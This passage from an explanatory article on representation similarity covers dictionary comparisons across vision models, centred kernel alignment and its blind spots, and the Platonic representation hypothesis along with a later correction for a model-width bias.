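Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary for each model and looked for the universal concepts in it. Counting a cosine above 0.5 as a match, they found 38% of the concepts in ViT's dictionary, 26% in DinoV2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random vectors had no matches. They take the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But Paulo and Belrose found that two ordinary dictionaries for the same model can also differ in most of their features. Training a second separate dictionary for each vision model would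 show how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

### Comparing whole spaces

Dictionaries are unnecessary if the question is only whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. The most common measure for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Put the activations of one layer in a table X, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron, and do the same for the other network in a table Y. After subtracting each neuron's average, compute the dot product between every two inputs in each network:

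K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

Both tables are n × n, even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. CKA is

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

A rotation R of the activation space turns X into XR, and the new table of dot products is XRRᵀXᵀ. Because RRᵀ is the identity for any rotation, this equals XXᵀ, so CKA doesn't change. Take two networks with two neurons each, where the activations of network B are those of network A rotated by 45 degrees:

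| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

In both networks, each input has a dot product of 1 with itself, inputs 1 and 2 have a dot product of −1, as do inputs 3 and 4, and all other pairs have a dot product of 0. The tables K and L are identical, so CKA is 1. Yet no neuron in A has a true counterpart in B, because every correlation between a neuron in A and one in B is 0.71 or −0.71. In a larger layer, with 1,024 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, a rotation can reduce every such correlation to about 0.03 in size while CKA stays at 1.

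Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores rotations because it would also ignore the order of neurons in a layer, which is arbitrary. They argued against a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, because its scores become meaningless once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs.

To test CKA, they trained ten image classifiers from different seeds and used similarity scores to match each layer with its counterpart in another network. The matches were correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 15.1% at best with SVCCA, the measure that Lan and colleagues later applied to dictionaries. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

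A high CKA score can come from a few directions with large variance. Suppose two networks share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 20 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other network. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 20), or 0.998, although 20 of the 21 directions don't match. Kornblith and colleagues found that in one late layer with 64 neurons, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

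CKA ignores rotation, so it can't provide evidence for or against universal neurons. Testing for them requires a measure that depends on the axes, such as the correlation between matched neurons. When de Varda and colleagues rotated the activations of language models, this correlation fell only slightly.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the evidence is that similarity scores between models rise as the models become more capable.

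Similarity scores can also rise merely because models get larger. Imagine two layers that have nothing in common, each with p neurons whose activations are independent random numbers. For n inputs, their expected CKA is about

p / (n + p)

With 1,000 inputs, this score is 0.09 for layers of 100 neurons and 0.91 for layers of 10,000. It rises because, in a wide layer, each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other inputs, so the two tables of dot products agree on their diagonals whatever the networks have learned. Deeper models can also score higher by chance if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, because more layers mean more comparisons.

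In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, much as Dravid and colleagues did in their baseline for neurons. Shuffling leaves the sizes of the models unchanged, and the original score counts only to the extent that it exceeds the scores after shuffling.

After this correction, the apparent convergence in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. The same bias may partly explain why Kornblith and colleagues found more similar representations in wider networks, although they found much lower similarity in untrained networks.

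After the correction, models still agreed about close neighbours, and scores for this agreement still rose with model size. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. A typical measure of this agreement finds the k inputs nearest to a given input in each model and counts how many the two models share. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours. Huh and co-authors' own measure is a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models; *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula.

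However, the distances between neighbours differed across models. For example, "cat" can be nearer to "dog" than to "car" in two models, but "car" may be twice as far away as "dog" in one and ten times as far in the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that this complicates the contrast between local and global similarity. The neighbour measures compare which inputs are close, while measures such as CKA compare how close they are, so the two kinds of measure differ in more than whether they are local or global.

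Shared neighbours are also weak evidence for shared directions. Suppose one network arranges faces from neutral to broadly smiling along a straight line, and another along a curve. Each face can have the same neighbours in both networks, but only the first network has a single direction that adds the same amount of smile to every face.
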